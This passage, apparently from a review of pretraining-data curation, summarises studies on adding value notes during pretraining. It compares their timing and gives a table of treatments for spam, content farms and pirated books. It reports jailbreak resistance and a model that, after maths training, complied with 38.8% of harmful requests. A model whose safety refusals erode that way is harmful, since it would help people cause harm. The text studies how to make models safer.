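After the same post-training, models that had the notes from the start of pretraining followed the list of values more closely than models that had them only at the end, and they made fewer risky choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas. The gap on the dilemmas grew from about 4 points in a model with 1.7 billion parameters to 19 points in one with 3 billion that had trained on five times as much text. Adding notes only at the end of pretraining was enough to make a model resist jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around its safety training. In all of these tests, the best models with notes also beat one that had learned nothing from the harmful pages. But the benefits shrank when the post-training examples were written in a different voice from the notes.

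The studies disagree about timing. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit by adding their examples in the last tenth of pretraining or later. Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, found that with ordinary text generation, models often resisted harmful requests best when safety measures such as rewriting began 20% to 60% of the way through pretraining. Adding text late at least takes less compute to test, because a developer can start from an existing base model.

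None of these studies treated spam as a category. Some harmful pages, such as those that promote fraud, are probably spam, but most spam would have stayed in every version of the text. The studies also tested refusals and moral choices, not factual accuracy. Minder and colleagues found that their models came to rank truthfulness above other values in dilemmas, but a model that chooses truthfulness in a dilemma can still invent a reference. To address this, a developer could add examples in which an assistant can't confirm a book's details and says so. They could also add a short note to a suspicious page pointing out that it gives no source for its dates, which would take much less work than rewriting the page.

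### Relying on post-training

Post-training seems to work very well when tested immediately. Right after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request, whatever their pretraining text. Differences appeared only after the maths training, when the model pretrained on unchanged web text complied with 38.8% of harmful requests. A developer who tested the models only before the maths training would have concluded that the pretraining text didn't matter. The offensive token groups that Miyashita found in a small Qwen model also survived post-training, though it isn't known whether they came from spam.

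How well post-training deals with junk probably depends on the problem. It can change a general habit, such as writing everything as a list or sounding like an advertisement, but it can't correct the publication dates of a million obscure books one at a time. It could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, or to check references with a search tool. Checking references this way cut broken links to below 1% in the earlier study. But ordinary post-training seems to have the opposite effect on citations, and cleaner pretraining text won't fix that.

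Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving all the junk in would be worthwhile only with far more computation than developers have today. Developers can therefore combine the options, removing what is clearly worthless and using tags, notes and post-training only for what they can't judge. The table gives a suggested treatment for each kind of page. The suggestions for download-bait pages and content farms are mostly inferences.

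| Kind of page | Treatment | Strength of the evidence | Check after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boilerplate on good pages | Extract the main text from the HTML and delete long repeated passages | Good for benchmark scores and memorisation, none for honesty | Let the model write without a prompt and search the corpus for exact copies |
| Keyword, gambling and pornographic spam | Remove it before building the vocabulary | Good that it creates faulty tokens, weak for other harm | Ask the model to repeat and explain its longest and rarest tokens |
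| Download-bait pages | Find the template and remove every page made from it | Weak, from theory and invented biographies | With search off, ask for details of the books and look for the pages' own errors |
| Content farms | Remove large farms by domain, and tag doubtful sites or give them less weight | Good that farms pass filters, weak that they harm a model | Compare accuracy on the farm's subjects with that of a model trained without the farm |
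| Pirated books | Replace them with licensed copies | The reason is legal, and nobody has shown that the text itself does harm | Give the model the opening of a book and see whether it recites the rest |
| Useful pages with low scores | Recover them with specific labels, then check again for spam | Moderate for maths and programming, none for honesty | Test truthfulness on obscure subjects as well as the usual benchmarks |
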